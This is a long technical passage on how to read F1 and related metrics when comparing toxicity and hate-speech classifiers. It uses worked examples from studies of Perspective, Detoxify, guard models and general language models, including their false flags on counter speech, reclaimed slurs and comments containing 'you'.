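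After their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues recommended that providers give better guidance on setting thresholds. That could prevent some poor choices. However, a higher threshold would reduce false alarms on counter speech and reclaimed slurs but miss more implicit hate, and a lower one would do the opposite.

Recalibration has the same limit. Vidgen and colleagues note that it makes scores easier to interpret but does not improve ROC AUC, because it leaves the order of the texts unchanged. Separate thresholds for different groups can change how comments about different groups rank against each other, but a friendly and a hostile comment about the same group stay in the same order.

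Even a perfectly calibrated score can't separate two identical texts. Suppose 30% of posts asking "Are you gay?" are taunts. Under the cost rule, a site should flag every post asking this if a wrong flag is less than three-sevenths as bad as a miss, and none otherwise.

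## How should F1 scores of different classifiers be compared?

Researchers usually set a threshold for each classifier and then rank the classifiers by F1, since one number is easier to rank than separate precision and recall scores. But classifiers that make very different errors can have the same F1, and the score also depends on factors outside the classifier, such as the share of toxic texts in the test set.

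### Opposite errors, same score

A classifier with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 0.64. So does one with 50% precision and 90% recall. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 comments, of which 90 are toxic:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% | 50% | 45 | 5 | 45 | 0.64 |
| Aggressive | 50% | 90% | 81 | 81 | 9 | 0.64 |

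F1 does not help in choosing between the two classifiers. A forum that removes flagged comments automatically would probably prefer the cautious classifier, which flags 5 harmless comments instead of 81. If moderators check every flag, the aggressive one may be better, because it misses only 9 toxic comments.

The reason for the tie is easier to see if F1 is written in counts, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, write it:

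F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 depends only on how many errors a classifier makes, counting both false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), for each true positive (TP). The cautious classifier makes 50 errors for 45 true positives and the aggressive one makes 90 for 81, which is 1.11 errors per true positive in both cases. Two classifiers with the same F1 can therefore differ in both the number and the kind of errors they make. *F* (2020), a paper on how to interpret F1, reports that some researchers doubt whether measures as different as precision and recall should be combined into one number.

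### Perspective and Detoxify on the same sentences

In *Why So Toxic?* (2022), Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues studied how harmless questions can provoke chatbots into abusive replies. They measured toxicity with Perspective. To check its accuracy, three of them labelled 950 sentences, a mix of questions and chatbot replies, and the majority label counted as correct. They compared Perspective, at a threshold of 0.5, with a model they call ToxicBert and a dialogue safety classifier, which sorts chatbot conversation into safe and unsafe.

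ToxicBert is a Detoxify model. Si and colleagues cite Detoxify's code repository as its source, and Hanu and Thewlis list "toxic_bert" among their downloadable models. ToxicBert is almost certainly Detoxify's "original" model, the only one of the three main models built on the language model BERT itself rather than a later variant. Si and colleagues don't state whether they used the Detoxify library or the Hugging Face copy of the model, and the two give different results.

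They also don't report how many of the 950 sentences were toxic, but one can estimate it. If a share π of texts is toxic, and a classifier has precision P and recall R, then the share of texts it gets wrong is:

share of errors = π × [(1 − R) + R × (1 − P) / P]

The first term in the brackets covers missed toxic texts and the second covers wrong flags. Si and colleagues report 92.9% agreement with Perspective's scores, or 7.1% errors, which gives a prevalence of about 7.7%. This prevalence also reproduces their reported correlation of 0.54, so the estimate is probably close. The last three columns below are based on an assumed 72 toxic sentences.

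| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 53% | 64% | 0.58 | 46 | 41 | 26 |
| ToxicBert (Detoxify) | 43% | 65% | 0.52 | 47 | 62 | 25 |
| Dialogue safety classifier | 78% | 27% | 0.41 | 20 | 6 | 52 |

Perspective and ToxicBert caught about the same number of toxic sentences, but ToxicBert also flagged about 20 more non-toxic sentences than Perspective did. Ranking the two by F1 makes sense here, because almost any user would prefer fewer false alarms at the same recall.

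The comparison with the dialogue safety classifier is harder. Its F1 is much lower than Perspective's, yet it made fewer errors, about 58 compared with 67. A site that considers a wrong flag and a miss equally bad should therefore prefer it. Perspective is the better choice only if a wrong flag is less than about three-quarters as bad as a miss. (In one place Si and colleagues give the safety classifier's recall as 21%, but that figure doesn't fit its F1 of 0.41.)

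Perspective still has the higher F1 because F1 also rises with the number of correct flags, so a classifier that flags a lot can make more errors and score higher.

### What flagging everything would score

An F1 of 0.58 may be good or bad, depending on how easy it is to get that score without reading the texts. A classifier that flags every text catches all the toxic ones, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals the prevalence π. Its F1 is therefore:

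always-flag F1 = 2 × π × 1 / (π + 1) = 2π / (1 + π)

*RUBRIC* (2026) gives the same formula for the F1 score of a classifier that flags every text. That score is 0.10 if 5% of the texts are toxic and 0.67 if half of them are. An F1 of 0.6 would be a good result on the first test set but worse than flagging everything on the second.

Lipton and colleagues proved that a classifier that can't tell toxic texts from non-toxic ones gets its highest expected F1 by flagging every text. If a share π of the texts is toxic and the classifier flags a random share q, its precision is π and its recall is q. Its F1 is therefore about 2πq / (π + q), which rises until q reaches 1.

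The same formula gives a second baseline, the F1 from randomly flagging as many texts as the classifier did. The table shows both baselines for tests from earlier sections. Where researchers published only error rates or precision and recall, the F1 scores are calculated from those.

| Test | Share toxic, hateful or harmful | Classifier | F1 | Always-flag F1 | Random flags, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
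| HateCheck | 69% | Perspective | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| HateBench | 46% | Perspective | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| | | Detoxify "original" | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| | | Detoxify "unbiased" | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Chatbot sentences | about 8% | Perspective | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| | | ToxicBert | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| QueerReclaimLex, in-group author | 15.5% | Perspective | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| | | Detoxify | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
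| QueerReclaimLex, out-group author | 82.4% | Detoxify | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| | | Perspective | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

Perspective has its highest F1 on HateCheck, but flagging every sentence there would give an F1 almost as high. Its F1 of 0.58 on the chatbot sentences is lower, but it is about four times the F1 from flagging every sentence in that set.

The results on reclaimed slurs are the easiest to misread. Detoxify seems to do much better on texts by out-group authors than on texts by in-group authors, but Dorn and colleagues' annotators judged most of the out-group texts harmful, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.90.

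A score below the always-flag baseline doesn't prove that a classifier is useless. On the out-group texts, a classifier that caught half of the harmful ones with no false positives would have an F1 of only 0.67. The random baseline is a fairer test of a classifier that flags few texts. Both tools fall slightly below it on the out-group texts, which is consistent with their precision there.

### How prevalence can reverse a ranking

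Suppose the three classifiers in the chatbot study kept the same recall and false positive rate, but the share of toxic sentences changed. Their F1 scores would be:

| Prevalence | Perspective | ToxicBert | Dialogue safety classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| About 8%, as in the study | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

When 1% of sentences are toxic, the dialogue safety classifier moves from last place to first in F1. Most errors are then harmless sentences wrongly flagged as toxic, and this classifier makes the fewest of them. At 50%, Perspective and ToxicBert tie, because Perspective's advantage is its lower false positive rate, which matters less when there are fewer harmless sentences.

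*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) shows algebraically that F1 falls as prevalence falls. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) plots combinations of recall and false positive rate that have the same F1. The slope of these lines changes with prevalence, so the increase in recall needed to offset a higher false positive rate changes too. Classifiers ranked by F1 on a balanced test set may therefore rank differently on a forum where abuse is rare, even if their error rates stay the same.

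### Which class counts as positive

Precision, recall and F1 describe how well a classifier finds one class, called the positive class, which in toxicity research is nearly always the toxic one. Lipton and colleagues point out that swapping the classes can change F1 by any amount. On HateCheck, Perspective has an F1 of 0.84 for finding hateful sentences. The same predictions give an F1 of only 0.56 for finding non-hateful sentences, with a precision of 68% and a recall of 48%. The lower F1 is more relevant to people who worry about harmless posts being flagged, but a table that reports F1 only for hate omits it.

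Researchers also decide which labels count as positive. HateXplain sorts posts into hateful, offensive and normal. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) used Detoxify as a reference system on this dataset, but they left out the hateful posts and tested only whether systems could tell offensive posts from normal ones. Detoxify's F1 in their test isn't comparable with its F1 in a test that includes the hateful posts, although both could be listed as "HateXplain" results.

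### Four F1 scores from one set of predictions

If researchers calculate F1 for both classes, they can combine the two results in several ways. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, report all the common ones. They studied discussions of otome games, romance games made mainly for women, on Reddit and on the Chinese platform Weibo. Two experienced players labelled 2,255 Weibo posts and 2,053 Reddit posts using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Perspective's results on Weibo were:

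| Score | What it combines | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic-class F1 | Nothing: it covers toxic posts only | 0.45 |
| Macro F1 | The plain average of F1 for toxic posts and F1 for non-toxic posts | 0.68 |
| Micro F1 | All decisions on both classes, pooled | 0.85 |
| Weighted F1 | The average of the two F1 scores, weighted by the number of posts in each class | 0.86 |

Perspective's F1 for non-toxic posts was about 0.91 because most posts were non-toxic and it classified most of those correctly. Macro F1 gives that result half of the weight, while weighted F1 gives it almost 90%, so Perspective's 37% precision on toxic posts hardly affects weighted F1.

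On the Weibo posts, a classifier that flagged nothing would have a toxic-class F1 of 0, but its macro F1 would be 0.47, its weighted F1 0.84 and its micro F1 0.89, which is higher than Perspective's. On Reddit, COLD, a classifier built for Chinese text, caught no toxic posts but had a weighted F1 of 0.94, the same as Perspective's.

These calculations assume that 10.7% of the Weibo posts were toxic, the only prevalence that fits Perspective's published precision, recall and accuracy. The figure is 18.5% according to Zhang and colleagues' description of their labels, and they don't explain the difference. A classifier that flags every post would have an F1 of 0.19 if 10.7% of posts were toxic and 0.31 if 18.5% were. Perspective's F1 of 0.45 is 0.26 higher than the first and 0.14 higher than the second.

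Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, proves that micro F1 equals accuracy when each text belongs to exactly one class and the average covers all classes. Opitz finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy, and shows that weighted F1 can rise when a classifier makes an additional error.

### Two formulas called macro F1

The usual macro F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores. But some researchers average precision over the classes, average recall over the classes, and then take the harmonic mean of those two averages. The choice can decide which classifier wins. The second column of scores below is calculated from Zhang and colleagues' results for Weibo:

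| Classifier | Precision, toxic posts | Recall, toxic posts | Average of F1 scores | Harmonic mean of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 37% | 58% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| COLD | 81% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Macro F1 is usually calculated as the average of the F1 scores for each class, but it can also be calculated as the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. Perspective ranks first by the usual formula and COLD by the other. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) warns that the harmonic mean can be misleadingly high for classifiers that strongly favour one class, as COLD does by flagging very little, and recommends the average of F1 scores. According to Opitz, the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5.

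Many papers don't state which F1 formula they used. Opitz examined 42 recent text classification competitions and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their measure. In 73.8%, the organisers gave no reason for choosing the measure, or only a stock phrase such as "as is standard". One team in a 2023 competition trained its model for the usual macro F1 formula and later learned that the organisers had used a different one.

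### Who chose the thresholds, and on which texts?

Zhang and colleagues set Perspective's threshold at 0.28 for Weibo and 0.20 for Reddit because these values gave the highest F1 on the labelled posts. They then reported F1 on the same posts. A threshold chosen this way fits chance features of the sample, so Perspective's F1 would probably be somewhat lower on new posts.

The tuning also gave Perspective an advantage over COLD and OpenAI's moderation service, which Zhang and colleagues ran at their default settings. On Weibo, Perspective's toxic-class F1 was 0.45, compared with 0.33 for COLD and 0.18 for OpenAI, and part of that lead may come from the tuning. Zhang and colleagues' own detectors, which are language models with a custom prompt, had a similar advantage because the researchers also chose the prompt by F1, apparently on the same posts.

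Few sites use Perspective with a threshold of 0.20 or 0.28. Si and colleagues used 0.5, and Habibi and colleagues call 0.8 the commonly used threshold. An F1 score measured at one of these thresholds is a poor guide to the tool's performance at another.

Running every classifier at its default threshold isn't a fair comparison. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers in Southeast Asian languages, found that F1 for two specially trained models peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell at higher thresholds. A comparison at 0.5 would have underrated both. A fairer method is to choose each classifier's threshold using one set of labelled texts and measure F1 on another. The first set needs enough toxic texts, because *RUBRIC* shows that when there are very few, changing one label can move the best threshold to the end of the scale.

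### The costs implied by maximising F1

Even if researchers tune every classifier fairly, choosing the threshold with the highest F1 implies a judgement about which error is worse. The sum 2TP + FP + FN equals the number of flagged texts plus the number of toxic texts, so:

F1 = 2TP / (texts flagged + toxic texts)

Suppose a site considers flagging one more comment, which has a probability p of being toxic. The flag adds 2p to the top of the fraction on average and 1 to the bottom. F1 rises only if 2p is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold is:

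threshold = highest F1 / 2

Lipton and colleagues proved this for calibrated scores. By the cost rule in the previous section, a threshold t is right for a site that considers a wrong flag t / (1 − t) times as bad as a miss. Setting t to half of F1 gives F1 / (2 − F1):

| Highest F1 | Best threshold | How bad a wrong flag is, if a miss counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
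| 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Nobody chose these weights, which depend on how well the classifier does on a particular test set. The worse it does, the less a wrong flag counts, which is a strange rule for deciding whether to remove someone's post. Because F1 can't exceed 1, tuning by F1 never gives a wrong flag more weight than a miss, so it could never produce the threshold of 0.8 that suited automatic removal in the previous section's example.

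Under the rule, whether a comment gets a flag also depends on the other comments in the set. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a comment with a 10% chance of being toxic gets a flag if every other comment is less likely to be toxic. If the others all have a 50% chance, the highest possible F1 is about 0.67 and the threshold is 0.33, so the comment gets no flag.

### How certain is an F1 score?

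If a test set has few toxic texts, a handful of decisions can noticeably change a classifier's F1 score, so reporting it to two decimal places can overstate its precision. A confidence interval shows the range of F1 values that fit the data reasonably well.

F1 isn't a simple proportion, but it is easy to convert into one. The Jaccard index J is the share of correct flags among all texts that are toxic, flagged or both:

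J = TP / (TP + FP + FN) = F1 / (2 − F1)

Standard methods give a confidence interval for J, and F1 = 2J / (1 + J) converts its two ends back. With the estimated counts from the chatbot study, the results are:

| Classifier | F1 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.58 | 0.49 to 0.67 |
| ToxicBert | 0.52 | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Dialogue safety classifier | 0.41 | 0.29 to 0.53 |

The intervals for Perspective and ToxicBert overlap a lot, so Perspective's lead of 0.06 is weak evidence that it would also win on other sentences. But the overlap doesn't show that the two are equally good, because both classified the same 950 sentences and probably misclassified many of the same ones. A better method is to draw thousands of random samples from the test set, calculate both F1 scores on each, and count how often ToxicBert scores higher. This requires each classifier's decision on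 every sentence, which most papers don't publish.

The uncertainty is greatest for the 464 texts in QueerReclaimLex whose wording reveals an in-group author, because probably only 15 of them were harmful. Detoxify's F1 on these texts was 0.08, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.14. Flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.06, which is within that interval, so Detoxify may have been unable to tell the harmful texts from the others. Perspective's F1 was 0.13, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.25.

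Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the texts as independent. QueerReclaimLex contains eight versions of each sentence, each with a different slur, so the 15 harmful texts could come from as few as two sentences.

### What to report besides F1

Papers should report precision and recall with every F1 score, and ideally the four confusion matrix counts as well. The false positive rate is also useful, because readers can combine it with recall to estimate precision at a different prevalence of toxic text.

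**F-beta.** If one error matters more, F-beta can give it more weight. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) defines it as:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

A β above 1 favours recall and a β below 1 favours precision. In the chatbot study, the choice changes the winner:

| Classifier | β = 0.5 | β = 1 (F1) | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
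| ToxicBert | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Dialogue safety classifier | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

F-beta makes the preference between precision and recall explicit, but few people could say which β matches the harm a wrong flag does on their site, and the score still depends on prevalence and the threshold. Researchers should choose β before they see the results, since they could otherwise pick the value that favours their own classifier.

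**Matthews correlation.** This is the correlation between a classifier's decisions and the labels. Unlike F1, it takes account of true negatives (TN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

This measure is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for any kind of random flagging, so it needs no separate baseline. On QueerReclaimLex's out-group texts it is roughly −0.1 for Detoxify and just below 0 for Perspective, so neither does better than random flagging there, despite F1 scores of 0.59 and 0.41. On HateCheck it is 0.42 for Perspective, which suggests weaker performance than the F1 of 0.84 does.

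Some want to replace F1 with Matthews correlation, but Opitz is less enthusiastic. Matthews correlation also changes with prevalence, it can rise after an additional error, and a value such as 0.42 has no simple meaning for a moderator. Opitz finds fewer faults in the average of the two classes' recall, which doesn't depend on prevalence and is 0.5 for random flagging. However, this average can be high even when precision is low. A classifier that flags 95% of toxic posts and leaves 95% of harmless ones unflagged scores 0.95, but at 1% prevalence only 16% of the posts it flags are toxic.

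Researchers can compare classifiers by holding one error rate constant and measuring the other. *ExpGuard* (2026), which evaluates moderation in specialised fields, reports the share of harmful content each system catches when it wrongly blocks no more than 1% or 5% of safe content. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) recommends this kind of test because averages over all thresholds can hide poor performance at very low false positive rates. A site that requires a minimum recall can instead compare precision at that recall, but the result will be realistic only if toxic content is about as common in the test set as it is on the site.

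Such comparisons need a score for each text, so they don't work for a service that returns only yes or no. They also need many harmless texts. QueerReclaimLex has about 113 harmless out-group texts, so a false positive rate of 1% there means that one text is wrongly flagged.

The **false positive rate for each kind of text** is the most informative figure to add for text that mentions identity groups, because an overall score doesn't show whether the errors fall on neutral mentions, counter speech or reclaimed slurs. Perspective's overall score of 0.84 on HateCheck, for example, doesn't show that it wrongly flagged nearly all the sentences that negate a hateful statement. However, each kind may have few examples, which makes its rate uncertain. Perspective wrongly flagged 11 of the 30 HateCheck sentences that innocently use a word that can also be a slur, or 37%, with a 95% confidence interval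 of about 22% to 54%.

A precision-recall curve shows every operating point a classifier can reach on a test set, so readers can find the one they need. *Reasoning's Razor* notes that many researchers recommend these curves when toxic texts are rare, because ROC curves can then look too favourable. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* argues instead for ROC AUC because it is more stable when prevalence changes. ROC AUC is better for comparing rankings across test sets with different prevalence, while a precision-recall curve from a site's own comments is better for predicting how many of its flags will be wrong. The area under either curve doesn't show the error rates at the site's own threshold.

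### A checklist for reading an F1 table

- Find the precision and recall behind each F1. If the table omits them, it can't show whether a classifier flags too much or too little.
- Find the share of toxic texts, π, and calculate 2π / (1 + π). Distrust a high F1 that barely exceeds this number.
- Compare F1 scores only if they come from the same texts with the same labels.
- Check whether F1 covers the toxic class alone or is a macro, micro or weighted average. For a macro average, look for the formula.
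- Check who set each threshold and on which texts. Tuning on the test set inflates F1, especially if the rival classifiers ran at their defaults.
- Count the toxic texts. With fewer than about 100, treat a difference of 0.05 as uncertain.
- Look for the exact model version, especially with Detoxify.
- Look for separate false positive rates on neutral mentions, counter speech and reclaimed slurs.

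## Do language-model moderators make fewer of these errors?

Language models tested in 2026 wrongly flagged far fewer of HateCheck's harmless sentences than Perspective did. Tests of other models on reclaimed slurs and ordinary news comments are much less favourable, and results vary widely between models.

### The options after Perspective

A site that used Perspective can switch to Detoxify, a hosted service such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a guard model, or a general language model with a prompt. Guard models are language models trained further to detect harmful content. Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and AllenAI's WildGuard are free to download.

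| Option | Output | Where the threshold lies | Who defines a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Scores from 0 to 1 | The user sets it | Jigsaw's raters, through the training data |
| OpenAI's endpoint | A score per category and a true-or-false flag | OpenAI sets it for the flag; users can set their own for the scores | OpenAI |
| Llama Guard 3 | "Safe" or "unsafe", with a category | Inside the model | A list of 14 hazard categories |
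| WildGuard | Yes or no: harmful request, harmful reply, refusal | Inside the model | Its training data |
| ShieldGemma | Probability that a text violates a written policy | The user sets it, often at 0.5 | Whoever writes the policy |
| General language model | Whatever the prompt asks for | Mostly in the prompt's wording | Whoever writes the prompt |

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability. ShieldGemma's score comes from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the answer to whether a text breaks the policy. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, got similar scores from general models by asking them to choose between option A (flag) and option B (don't flag):

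flag probability = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

Hu found that all six general models were overconfident, and corrected them by dividing the log-odds of each answer by a number fitted to labelled examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, that number was about 9, which lowers a 99% probability to 62%. Choosing the more likely answer is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. The correction changes no decisions at that threshold, so it removes no false positives there.

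Comparisons between these systems depend on how researchers turn each system's output into a decision. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) used OpenAI's and Llama Guard's own verdicts, but counted a text as flagged by Perspective if any of five scores reached 0.5. Under that rule, Perspective's false positive rate is at least as high as it would be using any one of those scores alone at the same threshold.

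### HateCheck's sentences

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) ran HateCheck in September 2026 on four models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful sentences, was between 0.953 and 0.966, compared with 0.69 for Perspective based on its 2020 results.

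Balanced accuracy B also limits how many harmless sentences a model can have flagged. If R is recall and F the false positive rate, then B = (R + 1 − F) / 2, so:

F = 1 + R − 2B

Because recall can't exceed 1, a model's false positive rate is at most 2 − 2B, where B is its balanced accuracy. For the weakest of the four models, that limit is 9.4%, compared with a false positive rate of 52% for Perspective. On counter speech that quotes hate, MiniMax was wrong on 27 of 173 sentences, while Perspective was wrong on 146.

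Some of the remaining errors come from HateCheck's definition of hate speech. All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences, and 24 of these abuse an individual or an unprotected target, as in "You are human garbage." A site that wants to catch toxicity would count those flags as correct. But reclaimed slurs are still a problem, and account for 8 of GLM's 13 false positives on sentences about Black people.

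The comparison may make the new models look better than they are. HateCheck's sentences and labels have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. The sentences are also much simpler than most real posts.

Language models have not always avoided these errors. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports error rates for three older models, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. It lists only the kinds of sentence each model got wrong most often, so the entries below for other kinds are upper limits.

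| Kind of harmless sentence | Perspective (2020) | Llama 3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention | 16% | 8% | under 24% | under 20% |
| Positive mention | 46% | 15% | under 24% | under 20% |
| Negated hate | 96% | 37% | under 24% | 22% |
| Counter speech that quotes hate | 84% | 94% | 77% | 85% |
| Counter speech that refers to hate | 82% | 80% | 42% | 69% |
| Reclaimed slur | 72% | 71% | under 24% | 48% |

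Llama 3 did better than Perspective on text that mentions an identity group, but no better on counter speech or reclaimed slurs. The switch to language models therefore doesn't by itself explain the low error rates of 2026.

Wang and Song also found that two of the four models missed hate against women more often than hate against other groups. They used 325 hateful templates, each filled in with seven groups in turn. Hy4's miss rate for women was 8.3 percentage points higher than its average for the other six groups, and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but classified the same sentence about women as personal dislike.

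### Machine-written statements about groups

Hu's test includes about 200 statements from ToxiGen, half of them harmless. The table compares the results of six general models with Perspective's results on ToxiGen in the 2025 audit, which used a larger selection of statements. The last column gives the precision calculated with the formula for a stream in which 5% of texts are toxic.

| System | Harmless statements flagged | Toxic statements missed | Precision at 5% prevalence |
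|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1% | 75% | 52% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1% | 72% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 28% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19% | 5% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33% | 2% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 61% | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 1% | 5% |

OLMo-2's error rates are almost the same as Perspective's, while Llama 3.1 flagged nearly everything, including a harmless statement about coming out to one's parents. Qwen2.5 32B is the most useful improvement because it caught 95% of the toxic statements. But if 5% of statements were toxic, about four in five of its flags would be wrong.

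These are fairly small models from 2023 and 2024, and each rate comes from about 100 statements. Hu also tested OpenAI's newer gpt-5.4-mini. On average, it flagged 10% of harmless texts and missed 19% of harmful ones across seven datasets that mostly cover other kinds of harm.

Guard models usually flag harmless text less often than general models do, but they can miss more harmful text. Averaged over six of the datasets, Llama Guard 3 flagged 5% of harmless texts and missed 35% of harmful ones. ShieldGemma flagged 4% and missed 50%, partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm. WildGuard had the best balance, flagging 13% of harmless texts and missing 11% of harmful ones, though its training data overlapped with one of the datasets.

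A model with a low average error rate can still make many errors about particular groups. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that guard models and filters for training data flag too many mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. People would have kept 91.3% of the content that guard models flagged. That puts precision at about 9%, although precision can also be this low when little of the content being checked should be removed.

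OpenAI's hosted service has no consistent advantage over Perspective either. In the 2025 audit, it flagged more harmless text than Perspective on ToxiGen but less on SBIC, and it had a lower F1 on the otome-game posts.

### Reclaimed slurs

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) provides the most direct test of Perspective's possible successors on reclaimed slurs. It uses the IYKYK dataset, which has 100 posts for each of three words: the N-word, an anti-gay slur and "bitch". Nearly all the posts come from Twitter or from DynaHate, an existing hate speech dataset.

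For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 annotators through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Each annotator labelled posts containing a slur used against a group they belonged to, and at least five people judged each post. For one question, they assumed that the post's author belonged to the group and said whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither. Pride and camaraderie counted as reclaimed uses, and "neither" counted as derogatory. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

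They tested four moderation systems (OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama). Perspective, with a threshold of 0.7 on its identity attack score, was the baseline. They measured agreement with the annotators using Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

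A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Over all three slurs, κ was between −0.10 and 0.30. For the N-word, nearly every system scored below 0, and the best, Llama 3.1, scored 0.04.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. It agreed with the annotators on 37% of posts. Because it flagged so many posts, chance alone would produce about 42% agreement, so its κ was about −0.08. Its precision was about 39%, slightly worse than the 41% expected from flagging posts at random.

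Llama Guard 3's policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of personal characteristics. Reclaimed uses of slurs don't fit that description, but Llama Guard flagged many of them, largely under the same hazard categories as derogatory uses.

Systems built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general models. ShieldGemma beat its base model, Gemma 2, while WildGuard did worse than WildLlama. Most of the newer systems had a higher F1 than Perspective, which was near the bottom. But labeling every post as reclaimed would be correct 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's endpoint beat that, both with a longer prompt.

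The result for OpenAI's endpoint is hard to interpret. Chance and Chang report that it gave a label and a written reason for each post, but they also describe its output as probability scores for fixed categories. They attribute the written answers to an "integrated configuration" that they don't explain. It is unclear how the endpoint could have followed a prompt unless a generative model was added, so these answers are weak evidence about the service a site would use. The category scores are more relevant. Many reclaimed uses got high scores for hate or harassment, while many derogatory uses of "bitch" got hate scores near zero.

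Several features of the test make the systems look worse than they may be:

- The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group. The basic prompt did not tell the models this, but the longer one did.
- "Neither" became "derogatory", although a post that quotes a slur or discusses its history may be neither reclaimed nor derogatory.
- WildGuard's developers built it to detect harmful requests to chatbots, not abusive posts.
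- Most of the systems date from 2024, and with 100 posts per slur the margin of error for accuracy is about ten percentage points.

The annotators also often disagreed. Chance and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random agreement. It was 0.21 for "bitch", 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.06 for the N-word. The systems also did best on "bitch" and worst on the N-word. Chance and Chang suggest that moderation systems recognise Black speakers' language least well. That may be true, but when annotators hardly agree, the majority label is partly random, and even a good system would get a low κ.

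### News comments

Yue and Vance used 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments to test whether language models can replace Perspective in research. Crowd annotators labeled 7.6% of the comments toxic by majority vote. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a smaller sample.

In that sample, Haiku caught 65% of the toxic comments and flagged 19% of the non-toxic ones, for a precision of about 22%. Sonnet caught 75% and flagged 23%, for a precision of about 21%. When Haiku instead rated comments from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many as the crowd did, its precision rose and its recall fell, both to about 36%.

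Some of these flags may reflect a stricter definition of toxicity rather than mistakes. But Yue and Vance also found that the models treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity, which is clearly an error. The table shows how often each labeller flagged comments that the crowd called non-toxic.

| Labeller | No "you" or similar word | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 12% | 51% |
| Sonnet | 17% | 52% |
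| Detoxify, flagging as many comments as the crowd | 3% | 8% |
| One crowd rater | 6% | 10% |

Haiku classified "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not when "you" was replaced with "they". Changing "you" to the third person throughout the sample reduced the share of harmless comments Haiku flagged from 19% to 16%.

Such errors can reverse a research finding. Replies deep in a thread contain "you" more often because people are answering each other. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies according to the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's.

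Detoxify has a similar weakness in relative terms. It flagged harmless comments with four or more such pronouns 3.2 times as often as those with none, compared with 4.1 times for Haiku. But the effect on Haiku's results is much larger because Haiku flags far more comments. The experiment tested pronouns rather than identity terms, but a question such as "Are you gay?" contains both.

### Can a better prompt correct the errors?

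Chance and Chang tested ShieldGemma with a statement added to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement in the study. But its scores fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones.

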